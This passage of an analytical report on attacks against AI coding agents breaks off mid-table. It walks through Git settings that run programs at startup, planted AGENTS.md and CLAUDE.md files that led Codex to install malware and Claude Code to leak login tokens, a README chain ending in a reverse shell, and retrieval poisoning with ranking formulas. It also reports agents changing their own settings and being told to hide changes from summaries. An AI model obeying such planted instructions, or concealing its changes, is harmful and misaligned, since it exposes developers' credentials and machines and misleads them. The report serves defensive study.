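| Greedy | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 59.3% |

The other four defences alter the choice of tokens in more complicated ways. One lowered the average slightly, and the other three didn't lower it. Retrieval helped most overall but made the JavaScript results considerably worse, which Djire and colleagues think may be due to a problem with their npm index or its settings. In the baited test, where the prompt told the model to install and use a fictitious package, more than half of the recommended packages were still fictitious under the best defences.

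These models are small, and their rates even without bait are several times those in Churilov's study. Retrieval from a registry also won't reliably exclude an attacker's package, because the registry will list it like any other.

### Have attackers registered these names?

Lanyado registered huggingface-cli as a demonstration, and Eriksen registered react-codeshift to keep it from attackers. Other packages under names that models suggest are malicious. Xygeni describes one on npm, unused-imports, which models suggest instead of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Churilov found that someone had registered one of the invented names from his experiment with malware after April, and that npm had since removed it. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before his experiment. npm now holds 13 of these itself, so an attacker can't simply take them again.

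These cases don't establish that the attackers got the names from a model, since somebody could have registered unused-imports to catch people who forget the first part of the real name. The reports also don't trace any infection to a model's suggestion.

Churilov's list of shared invented names, which he had meant to keep private, was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. This gave some evidence on how quickly people register such names. Over roughly that period, someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the study was too small to detect an increase unless the rate rose to about 10% or more.

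Of the 25 new packages, one contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of malicious ones could be from 1 to 23.

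## What happens when an agent opens someone else's repository?

An agent that opens a stranger's repository receives a whole folder at once, and some of the files can configure the agent itself. The developer of the upload service might find a project that resizes images, copy it to her laptop, start a coding agent in the folder and ask it to get the project running. The table shows what typically happens in the first minute, though the order varies between products.

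| Step | What the agent does | Text or code? | Has it asked her to trust the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git status | Runs Git to find the branch and the changed files | Code can run | No |
| Trust prompt | Asks whether she trusts the folder | Neither | It asks now |
| Project settings | Applies the folder's settings and starts any tools they name | Code can run | Yes |
| Instruction file | Adds AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to the context | Text | Yes, perhaps months ago |
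| README | Opens the documentation and source code | Text | Usually |
| Setup | Installs what the project needs and starts it | Code runs | Usually, and it may ask again about each command |

The model takes no part in the first three steps.

### Git settings that start a program

Git, the version control program, keeps a project's history and settings in a hidden folder called `.git`. Some of these settings specify a program for Git to run, such as one that quickly reports which files have changed in a very large project. But whoever prepares the folder can specify any program, and Git will run it with the permissions of the person who opened the folder.

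Coding agents run Git automatically at startup. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight ways to exploit this, under the name GitSpawn. According to Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026), all seven agents Manifold tested were vulnerable: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. The attacker's program ran before the model's first turn, before any sandbox applied and before the agent asked the user to approve anything.

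Whether the attack works depends on how the developer got the folder. Cloning a repository downloads its files and history but not the sender's local Git settings, so a hostile setting isn't copied. A zip file, shared drive or USB stick can carry the hidden `.git` folder, which contains those settings. Digital Matters points out that web agencies often inherit old sites this way. Zip files from GitHub's download button leave out `.git`, so the risky ones are those somebody made from their own working copy.

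Git itself causes this behaviour, and agents only trigger it sooner. grith, which sells a security layer for coding agents, put a hostile setting in a folder and ran an ordinary Git status check without an agent, and the program specified in the setting started. The same thing would happen to a developer who unpacked the folder and checked its status herself.

grith then tried two defences. A safeguard that Git introduced in 2022, and that people often recommend, did not stop the program. Overriding the setting on every call, as Claude Code now does, did. Digital Matters advises Claude Code users to have version 2.1.265 or later, although in September it still described one route in Claude Code as unresolved. Users can't solve the problem with a global Git setting, because the folder's own settings take precedence.

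Overriding settings one by one also tends to leave gaps, and GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes one. DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a Git client for people who work with AI assistants, already blocked four settings that could start a program, but not a fifth kind. This kind assigns programs to individual files under names that the repository's author makes up, so no fixed list can cover it. The attacker's program ran when a developer viewed the changes to a file. A comment in the product's code had mentioned the gap. The makers have since released a fix, but GitLab found the same class of flaw in several widely used agents and has not yet published the full details.

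### What does trusting a folder permit?

The trust prompt is supposed to appear before any of the folder's code runs. A separate flaw in Cursor's command-line agent let code run before the prompt, and this time an ordinary clone was enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* explains that the flaw was in a feature that gives the agent its own copy of the project to work in. To prepare the copy, the agent immediately ran a setup command from a file in the repository. The command ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched the sandbox on.

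Manifold reported this on 20 July, and three days later Cursor made the command wait for the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. It argued that the victim has to open an attacker's repository, and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around workspace trust. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. Cursor's second argument is hard to reconcile with its fix, because before the fix the command did not wait for the trust prompt. Manifold says the sandbox problem remains.

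Even when the trust prompt works, accepting it permits more than most people would expect. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) tested what a repository could do after a user trusts it but before she types a request. In Codex, the project's settings can specify a local tool server, a program that runs on the developer's machine and gives the agent extra functions. Codex started this program as soon as the project opened.

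The attack on Claude Code was less direct and relied on a project's settings, which can change where the computer looks for programs. Datadog Security Labs used this to make Claude Code's automatic Git check run a file named Git from the repository. That file could pass each request to the real Git, so everything appeared to work. Neither attack needed the model to reply or the user to approve a command. The tests used Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185.

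Codex asks for a second decision about a project's automatic commands, called hooks. It computes a hash of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. This stops a repository from silently adding or changing a hook. But the hash doesn't cover scripts the definition refers to, so somebody could later change a script without triggering another review. The local tool server had no second review.

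Attackers already use configuration files that run commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* analyses a commit that Miasma, a form of the Shai-Hulud worm, made to a public JavaScript project. The commit looked like a routine dependency update but added six files. Five were small configuration files for different tools, and each launched the sixth, which stole credentials. The sixth file was too large for GitHub's code search to index, so a search could find only the configuration files. SafeDep counts 121 affected repositories.

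Other attackers pose as employers. Datadog Security Labs mentions a campaign that Microsoft documented, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and the editor then ran one of the project's tasks. Google Cloud describes a malicious editor configuration file in a supposed coding challenge, which security engines failed to detect for several days. Candidates have a strong reason to click "trust", since they can't do the test otherwise.

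The prompt also appears before the agent has examined anything, so a developer who wants the agent's help in deciding whether a project is trustworthy has to answer without it. Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the answer like a decision to run the project's setup script, and opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment that holds no credentials.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

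An instruction file does nothing until a model acts on it, but the agent adds it to the context without being asked.

Forever Security, which monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, reported an attack that used an AGENTS.md file. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the report to 22 October 2026. Forever had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The file was in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running, and contained the instruction to install the package.

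Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever suspects a website, because common browsers let a page save a file to Downloads without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this with a harmless file. Operating systems usually ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they have no such check for a text file.

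OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks an AGENTS.md file in the current directory above a stray text file in a downloads folder, but the planted file was both. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The earlier answer to the trust prompt then also covers files that arrive later.

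Forever then tested the file on Codex. The document is 13 KB long and looks like dull engineering guidelines. Its length and appearance seem to matter, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. In more than 90% of attempts with the full document, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package before it began the user's task. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, would also have started the attacker's program. The researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program in most of the tests and ran the real malware once, in an isolated virtual machine.

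Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different attack for it. Their CLAUDE.md contained an instruction to make a small settings change that would send Claude Code's requests through an outside server, which the file described as a company gateway. Each request carries the user's login token, so the researchers could capture the token and use the victim's account without running any code on the victim's machine. Claude Code made the change about half the time. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers also ran code on the machine within the same session.

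The two rates can't be used to compare the agents, because one attack involved a package and the other a change of server. Help Net Security applies the 50% figure to the settings change, but Clubic says Claude Code completed the whole chain in about half the attempts. All the figures come from Forever's own tests, and Help Net Security gives neither the number of attempts nor the models used. Forever also reports that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads at least sometimes, but companies that pay to have their agents monitored probably use them more than most.

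Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. In an earlier NVIDIA test, described in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a malicious dependency detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file telling Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of the summary of changes. OpenAI took a similar view of that test, concluding that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised dependency already poses.

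That is mostly right, because a dependency that can write files can do plenty of harm without a model's help. But the delay would have stayed in the project's source code after the dependency was gone. OpenAI's argument is also weaker for the Downloads case, because the attacker starts with no code running on the machine and uses a text file to get it running.

### A setup step that leads outside the repository

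The last step in the table runs code by design. Someone who asks an agent to get a project working expects it to follow the README, install packages and fix whatever goes wrong.

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, used those expectations in a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team. They prepared a repository that looked normal and asked Claude Code to set it up. SoylentNews' *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* goes through the sequence:

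1. Claude Code found setup notes for what looked like a common monitoring tool.
2. The tool failed with an error the first time it ran.
3. To fix the error, Claude Code ran the tool's initialisation command.
4. That command started a script, which fetched a piece of text from the internet's domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to look up addresses.
5. The script decoded the text and ran it. This opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can give commands on the victim's machine.

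Claude Code and the developer saw only a message that the environment was ready. The attacker then had the developer's permissions, including access to her keys and documents.

The error made the attack less conspicuous because the README didn't have to tell the agent to run anything suspicious. An agent that hits an error will look for a fix on its own. Fetching the text through DNS also made the attack harder to notice, since nearly every program makes DNS requests and scanners had no suspicious download address to check.

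SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* says the repository contained no malicious instructions or code. The final payload was stored elsewhere, so something the agent ran had to fetch text from outside and execute it. A reviewer who followed the whole chain could have found that step and objected to it without knowing what the text would be, but she could not have established that the text was safe, because its owner can replace it at any time after the review.

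Setup notes can also lead an agent to leak data. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes a study in which the attacker's instruction looked like a routine installation step, such as synchronising files. Agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

### Can a model judge whether a repository is safe?

A developer can ask an agent to inspect a repository and report anything dangerous before using it. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, designed an attack called Friendly Fire that targets this inspection.

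AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how the institute's researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. A short note in the README recommended running a script as a routine security check. The script launched a malicious program disguised as the compiled version of a harmless source file next to it. When the researchers asked an agent to test the project's security, it found the script, judged it to be part of the job and ran it.

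The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in optional modes where a classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and the user is asked about the rest. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) notes that the attack needs one of these modes. It doesn't need the user to accept a trust prompt, because a README is not a settings file.

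Some models noticed part of the deception. In some runs, Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match its supposed source but ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained a prompt injection, neither found one. An attack is evidently harder to recognise when it is a polite recommendation that fits the user's request than when it is an order that conflicts with it. Claude Code had previously stopped a much cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of another library told agents to delete all its tests and code, and Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood every template in McCauley and colleagues' tests.

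The institute says it repeated the attack successfully many times but gives no success rate. It has published a harmless version so that others can check the result. It contacted Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack falls outside both companies' disclosure policies.

The same attack worked unchanged on four models, which is good evidence that those four share a weakness. It doesn't establish Milanov and Khlaaf's conclusion that no model update can fix the problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The experiment better supports the practical recommendation not to let an agent that can run commands process untrusted code on a machine that matters. A model that could only read the files would not have started the program. The request for "security testing" also gave the agents a good reason to run code.

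### Names that disturb a model's reasoning

A model that only reads code can still reach the wrong verdict. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a copy-guided attack, a way to cause this without any readable instruction. The attack targets reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When these models analyse code, they usually repeat names from it in their reasoning, as in "Looking at the variable v".

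The most recent tokens have a particularly strong influence on the next one. An attacker can't write in the model's reasoning, but he can choose a name in the code that the model is likely to copy there. Let i be the user's request, t the planted name, p the model's reasoning up to the point where it repeats the name, and y the text that the attacker wants next. The search looks for the t with the lowest value of

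loss(t) = −log Pr(y | i, code containing t, p, t)

The planted name appears twice after the bar, once in the code and once as the model's own copy. A low loss means y is likely to follow the copy.

Li and colleagues chose five targets for y: endless repetition, an answer that ends early, a refusal, reasoning that ends early, and a statement that a safe function was vulnerable. They replaced one function name in a single 35-line smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) that had no vulnerability. The model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters.

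The attacker doesn't know the user's exact request or how the model will reason, so he would like one name that works for many of each. The researchers tried to approach that goal in stages:

| What the search had to handle | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the copy in the reasoning, with the name in the code held fixed | All five targets reached |
| The same name in both places, for one request and one line of reasoning | Three of five reached, at about six hours per case |
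| One request and 25 lines of reasoning | Not completed, with an estimate of 80 days |
| 25 requests and 25 lines of reasoning | Not completed, with an estimate of over 8,000 days |

In the first row, the name in the code and the "copy" in the reasoning are different strings, so this is a rehearsal rather than an attack. In the second row they match, and the search could produce repetition, refusal and the false verdict. But the attacker would have to predict the request and the reasoning exactly. The paper's abstract calls the attack reliable, which fits these results only if one ignores that condition.

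The search also needs the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the probability of y, so like Yang and colleagues' search for broken words, it works only on a model whose weights the attacker has. Li and colleagues do not settle whether a name found this way would also work on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, as Yang and colleagues' text did on Copilot.

The time estimates are a weaker barrier than they look because they apply to one graphics card. An attacker with 80 cards might finish the 80-day search in little more than a day if the work divides well. Larger models would take longer, however, and 8,000 days is about 22 years.

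One version needed no search. Li and colleagues made a name by repeating the word "LOOP" several times, and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters repeated it until it reached its output limit, whether they asked it to find vulnerabilities, summarise the code or repair it. A person would notice such a name immediately, but an automated pipeline might not. A pipeline that treated a missing verdict as a pass would let the code through.

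Somebody who wants to hide malicious code would prefer the model to label it safe. The researchers suggest that the same method could do this, but they only got the model to label safe code vulnerable. Such a false alarm wastes a developer's time and makes her less likely to use the repository.

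## How does public code reach a model through retrieval, and how much poisoned code does it take?

Public code can reach a model even if nobody clones the repository. Some systems search a collection of public code or documentation for each request and add the closest matches to the context. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented code generation. The indexed collection is the knowledge base, and the component that ranks its pieces against a request is the retriever. Poisoning here means placing harmful material in the knowledge base so that the retriever will pick it, without tampering with the model's training data.

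Someone who wanted to get a function like the carelessly written `save` in the upload example into other people's prompts would have to get it through six steps.

| Step | What the system does | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copies public repositories, datasets or manuals | Anyone who can publish there |
| Filter | Discards material that the operator doesn't want | The operator, who sets the rules |
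| Split | Cuts files into functions or short passages | The operator, and the author through the file's layout |
| Index | Records each piece's words, or converts it to numbers | The operator, and the author through names and comments |
| Rank | Compares the pieces with the request | The author and the developer, through their wording |
| Insert | Adds the top results to the prompt | The operator, who decides how many |

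The first four steps usually happen before the developer asks anything. Splitting can do damage even without an attacker, because it may separate a function from the check its caller performs. The function then looks like code that needs no check.

Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that scores each piece in the retriever's shortlist together with the request. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) attacks a system that includes one.

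### Matching words and matching meaning

Older retrievers compare words. The best-known method, BM25, gives each piece a score that adds up the following over every word t in the request:

rarity(t) × n(t) × (k + 1) / (n(t) + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here n(t) is how many times the word occurs in the piece, L is the piece's length divided by the average length, and k and b are settings. Rare words count more, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long pieces lose some of their score.

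Newer retrievers use embeddings, the lists of numbers that let an assistant search a developer's own project by meaning. They compare the request's list with each piece's by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.

Suppose the developer asks for code to "save an uploaded image". The knowledge base holds a sound function for storing files and another for resizing images, and then an attacker adds a third function. This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones often have around a thousand. The request's embedding is (0.80, 0.60). Every embedding here is a vector of length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

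| Piece | Its comment | Request words it shares, leaving out "an" | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound function | "write the client's file under a safe name" | 0 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Image resizer | "shrink an image and save the result" | 2 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| Attacker's function | "save an uploaded image" | 3 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |

Suppose the system inserts only the top result. Before the attacker adds his function, the embedding retriever picks the safe function and word matching picks the resizer, which doesn't help. Afterward, both pick the attacker's function, which has the same path traversal flaw as `save`. The safe example is still there unchanged, but the attacker's comment resembles the request more closely. If the system inserted two results, the embedding retriever would supply both versions, and the model could use either.

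The text that moves a piece of code up the ranking may also be invisible. Gadey and colleagues describe an earlier attack, RAG-Pull, that puts hidden characters in public code or in the request to steer the retriever towards malicious code.

### What does retrieval gain?

Developers adopted retrieval mainly to make generated code work more often, since an example or an up-to-date manual can supply details the model lacks. The three poisoning studies below show little about the size of that gain, because none ran the generated programs against functional tests with and without retrieval.

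The nearest measurement comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. They compared each generated function with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The knowledge base contained the reference answers, and an embedding retriever ranked the right one first for 79% of requests, compared with 14% for BM25. Before any poisoning, CodeLlama's answers scored 0.77 with the embedding retriever and 0.17 with BM25. A model can copy an answer that is in its prompt, so these scores show that models follow retrieved code closely, which matters for poisoning, but they don't show how much retrieval helps with a new task.

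Retrieval can also make answers worse, as it did for JavaScript package names in Djire and colleagues' tests.

### Assistants that look things up

Copilot's agents can search other GitHub repositories, and many assistants can search the web. A developer can also connect her assistant to a documentation server, a program that finds current manuals for software libraries and passes them to the model. These servers commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data.

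One of the most popular is Context7, which the company Upstash operates. It supplies documentation to Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf and has more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Unlike the systems in the studies below, which search a fixed collection of functions, a documentation server can return new text whenever somebody updates an entry. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker can exploit this by changing the poisoned content over time.

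Context7 also had a more direct weakness, which researchers at Noma Labs named ContextCrush. A library's maintainer could write "Custom Rules" for assistants, and the server delivered them with the documentation. According to SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants*, nobody checked or filtered these rules. An attacker could register a fake library, write malicious rules for it and wait for a developer's assistant to look the library up. According to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the rules could make an agent send out credentials from the developer's files and then delete files. The entry lists versions up to 2.1.2 as vulnerable.

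Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 prompt injection via custom AI instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. The ratings probably differ partly because VulnCheck's detailed scores record no damage to Context7 itself but high damage to the systems connected to it, which for a developer means her own computer. Upstash has since added filtering, according to PointGuard AI's *Poisoned Documentation Could Hijack AI Coding Assistants*.

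Context Hub, which the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng launched in March 2026, gives agents current documentation so that they don't use outdated or non-existent functions. Outsiders can contribute to it through a public repository. *New AI documentation service exposes coders to poisoning attack* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security researcher Mickey Shmueli, in which agents added fake packages to projects after reading poisoned documentation. Anthropic's Opus models caught some of the attacks, and cheaper models caught almost none. The demonstration covers only what happens after a maintainer has accepted the poisoned pages, so it shows little about how easily an attacker could get them accepted.

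### One poisoned function among 12,053

Lin and colleagues published the first large measurement of poisoned code examples in February 2025, using models available in 2024. They started from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities with both the vulnerable and the fixed version of each function. Removing very short functions and tests left 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, covering 236 types of weakness.

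The 12,053 fixed versions formed the clean knowledge base. Each function needed a request that a developer might make for it. Where the original code had no suitable comment, a language model wrote the request from the fixed version. The researchers checked 100 requests per language and found that 86% described the function accurately.

The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B, CodeLlama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B) with two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding model Jina. In the main experiments, the retriever supplied one example per request. The attacker knew what the developer would ask for but had no access to either retriever, so the attacker used a different embedding model to pick the vulnerable functions closest to the request and added between one and nine of them to the code being searched.

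This table gives the share of generated functions that were vulnerable:

| | Jina, no poison | Jina, one poisoned | Jina, nine poisoned | BM25, no poison | BM25, one poisoned | BM25, nine poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama-3 | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
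| *Retrieved examples that were vulnerable* | 0% | 38% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 7% |

According to the paper's abstract, one poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. That is CodeLlama's total with the Jina retriever, and it includes the 29% that was already vulnerable without poisoning, so the poisoned example added 19 percentage points. For the other three models, the increase was 16 to 19 points.

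Even that increase averages over many requests for which the poison never reached the model. The retriever picked the vulnerable function only 38% of the time. If CodeLlama wrote vulnerable code at its usual 29% for the other 62% of requests, its rate r for the affected ones follows from

48% = 62% × 29% + 38% × r

which gives r ≈ 79%. On these figures, CodeLlama usually wrote vulnerable code when it received a vulnerable example.

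The 79% figure may be somewhat too high. Lin and colleagues also measured CodeLlama's rate directly for requests that retrieved a vulnerable example, in a version of the experiment with five poisoned functions. For the ten most dangerous weaknesses on a widely used list, the rates ranged from 35% to 82%, with seven between 53% and 73%. Those figures pool both retrievers and leave out most of the 236 weaknesses, so they are only a rough check.

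The other reason comes from the BM25 results. With nine poisoned functions, CodeLlama's vulnerable output rose by 10 points, although the retriever had picked a vulnerable example for only 7% of requests. A change to 7% of the prompts can't account for a 10-point rise, so some of the rise must have another cause, such as variation in the model's answers or in the judging. If 5 of the 19 points in the Jina result had the same cause, the implied rate would be 66% instead of 79%.

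### Why did BM25 retrieve so little poison?

The attacker picked functions with an embedding model, so they were close to the request in meaning but didn't necessarily share its words. Jina, another embedding model, tended to rank the same functions highly, but BM25, which matches words, didn't.

BM25 was also bad at this task. It found the right function first only 14% of the time, so it will miss most of the relevant poisoned code too. A developer who switched to BM25 as a defence would therefore lose most of the useful examples as well. The defence might also fail, because an attacker who expected word matching could copy likely request words into his comments, as in the worked example. Lin and colleagues didn't test such an attacker.

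The models wrote vulnerable code more often when the retrieved example was more similar to the request, with the average rate rising from 28% for the least similar examples to 53% for the most similar. The experiment's design explains part of this increase. The attacker had chosen poison that resembled the request, so the most similar examples were also the most likely to be vulnerable. Giving the models three examples instead of one made little difference, raising the average from 46% to 49% with Jina and five poisoned functions.

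The type of weakness mattered more. When the models received a vulnerable example, they wrote vulnerable code 79% of the time for cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests. The rate was 36% for uploads of dangerous file types, which the developer's "PNG and JPEG only" is meant to prevent.

### What if the attacker doesn't know the request?

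It is a strong assumption that an attacker knows a developer's request in advance, so Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see the knowledge base but not the requests. This attacker grouped the knowledge base's functions by similarity, selected the most typical ones in each group, and added the vulnerable function most similar to each, because typical code should match more of developers' requests.

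| Poisoned functions added, relative to the clean collection | Vulnerable examples among those Jina retrieved | CodeLlama's vulnerable output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 29% |
| 20% (about 2,400) | 9% | 36% |
| 60% (about 7,200) | 27% | 44% |
| 100% (about 12,000) | 42% | 52% |

An attacker who had to add 2,400 functions for a 7-point increase would be easy to notice. Lin and colleagues conclude that keeping requests secret makes poisoning much harder.

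But the two counts measure different things. In the experiment with known requests, each request had its own poisoned function, which had a 38% chance of being retrieved. Covering all 12,053 requests this way would take about 12,000 functions, about as many as the attacker without advance knowledge used to reach 42%. A poisoned function was therefore about equally effective in both cases. Advance knowledge lets the attacker target one developer or one common task and ignore the rest, which is enough for most purposes because he may want only a single vulnerable upload handler.

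### How reliable is the judge?

A language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, classified the generated functions as vulnerable or not, using descriptions of known vulnerabilities and their fixes. Conventional scanners were poorly suited to this because the functions were isolated fragments that often wouldn't compile.

Two of the researchers reviewed a sample by hand and put the judge's accuracy at 77–81%. The paper's detailed results range from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. An error rate of about one in five is large compared with the 29% baseline, some of which may be false alarms.

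The measured increase from poisoning is more trustworthy than the baseline. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with and without poison, the measured increase is too small, because the judge misses some of the new vulnerabilities and had already wrongly flagged some safe code in the baseline. The increase would be too large only if the judge was more likely to flag code that looked like a known vulnerable example, whether or not the flaw was still there. The review sample can't rule this out, because it came entirely from GPT-4o's answers in one poisoned condition.

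Lin and colleagues suggest a simple countermeasure, inserting the second most similar example or a random one from the top few, but they haven't tested it. In the worked ranking, the embedding retriever's second choice after the attack is the sound function. Before the attack, however, its second choice was the resizer, so the developer would usually get worse examples in exchange for protection against a rare attack. An attacker who expected the change could also add two poisoned functions.

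### A function made to order

An attacker who searches a list of old vulnerabilities may not find one that fits the request. For example, a path traversal flaw from a program that unpacks archives may be a poor match for a request about downloading log files. In September 2026, Gadey and colleagues tested an attacker who writes his own vulnerable example instead.

The attacker guesses a common task and chooses a weakness that fits it. Then he takes a sound public function for the task and replaces the step that makes it safe. In one example, the original function checks that a requested file is inside the log folder, and the altered one only trims spaces from the file's name. He also adds a comment claiming that the code validates all paths. He then publishes the function and hopes that someone includes it in a knowledge base. He knows nothing about the victim's retriever, model or defences,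 and makes only one altered function per task.

The researchers prepared 85 of these functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, with ten types of weakness. They added them to the same 12,053 fixed functions Lin and colleagues had used, so the poisoned functions made up 0.7% of the collection. They again used Jina as the retriever, this time with a re-ranker, and gave the model the top three results. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the answer contained the weakness the attacker had chosen.

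All 85 poisoned functions reached the top three for their requests. Code Llama gave the fullest set of results:

| Condition | Answers with the chosen weakness, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Sound functions in place of the poison | 25 |
| Poison with false safety comments | 79 |
| Poison without the comments | 77 |
| Poison with comments, reworded requests | 78 |
| Poison with comments, and a defence called CodeGuarder | 60 |

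The poisoning therefore made 54 more of the 85 answers vulnerable, an increase of about 64 percentage points. The models followed the code itself, and the false comments had almost no effect, so removing every comment from the retrieved functions would have prevented at most a couple of these failures.

Rewording the requests didn't help either, which suggests that an attacker needs to guess the task but not the developer's exact words. When the researchers tried 50 requests that the attacker hadn't anticipated, poisoned code reached the top three results for eight of them, and six of those eight answers had the weakness. The sample is small, but the effect is larger than one might expect from 85 poisoned functions among 12,000.

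The other two models, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, each wrote the chosen weakness 68 times. CodeGuarder, which a team including Lin developed, adds relevant security advice to the prompt. It reduced the count to 34 for Qwen and 51 for DeepSeek. The researchers don't report how many vulnerable answers the models gave with CodeGuarder and no poison, so the attack's share of the remaining cases is unknown.

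The measured rate also depends on the judge. GLM-5.1 flagged the weakness in 80% of Qwen's undefended answers, while a second, smaller judge flagged it in all of them. The researchers used GLM-5.1, the more conservative judge, for their main results.

Qwen's answers scored 0.594 for similarity to the poisoned functions, but only 0.169 for similarity to the original functions that the attacker altered. If the attacker had changed just one call, the two scores would have been almost the same, so the poisoned functions must differ from the originals by much more than the published examples suggest. They may also have fitted the requests better, which would account for some of the 54-answer difference in the comparison with sound code.

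Gadey and colleagues report that their attack is much stronger than that of Lin and colleagues, with average success of 97% against 67% on four shared weaknesses, but the two figures aren't comparable. Gadey and colleagues wrote their examples for tasks they had selected and counted only one weakness per task. The 67% covers whatever vulnerable functions the retriever found in a public dataset, and a different model did the judging. It is still plausible that an example written for a specific task works better than one retrieved from a public dataset.

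None of the three models is close to the current frontier. Larger models might recognise a missing path check and restore it, as some did with other planted material, but nobody has reported testing them against this attack.

### Manuals that recommend the wrong package

Retrieved text can also lead a model to a malicious package. With slopsquatting, the attacker has to wait for a model to invent a package name. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker instead chooses the name, publishes a package under it and plants documentation that recommends it.

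The attacker can add documents to the knowledge base but can't change or delete existing ones. He doesn't know the developer's request, but he has a large set of similar ones. He takes genuine documents about a popular package, such as the plotting library matplotlib, and adds two things to each.

One technique is to recommend the package in a code comment next to the line that imports it, for example by describing `matplotlib_safe` as a more secure replacement. The researchers had language models write candidate recommendations, translated them into eight languages, and kept the version that worked best on a small open model.

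The other addition is a short string of meaningless text that moves the document up the ranking. If D is the document, E converts text into an embedding and Q stands for the sample requests, the search looks for the string s with the highest value of

average over Q of similarity(E(D with s), E(Q))

To find it, the attacker needs an embedding model he can run himself. The method resembles the search Yang and colleagues used for their broken words, but it aims to influence the retriever instead of the code model.

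The researchers kept a fifth of their requests for testing and gave the model ten retrieved documents each time. An attempt succeeded if the model's code imported the attacker's package.

| Genuine package and planted name | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
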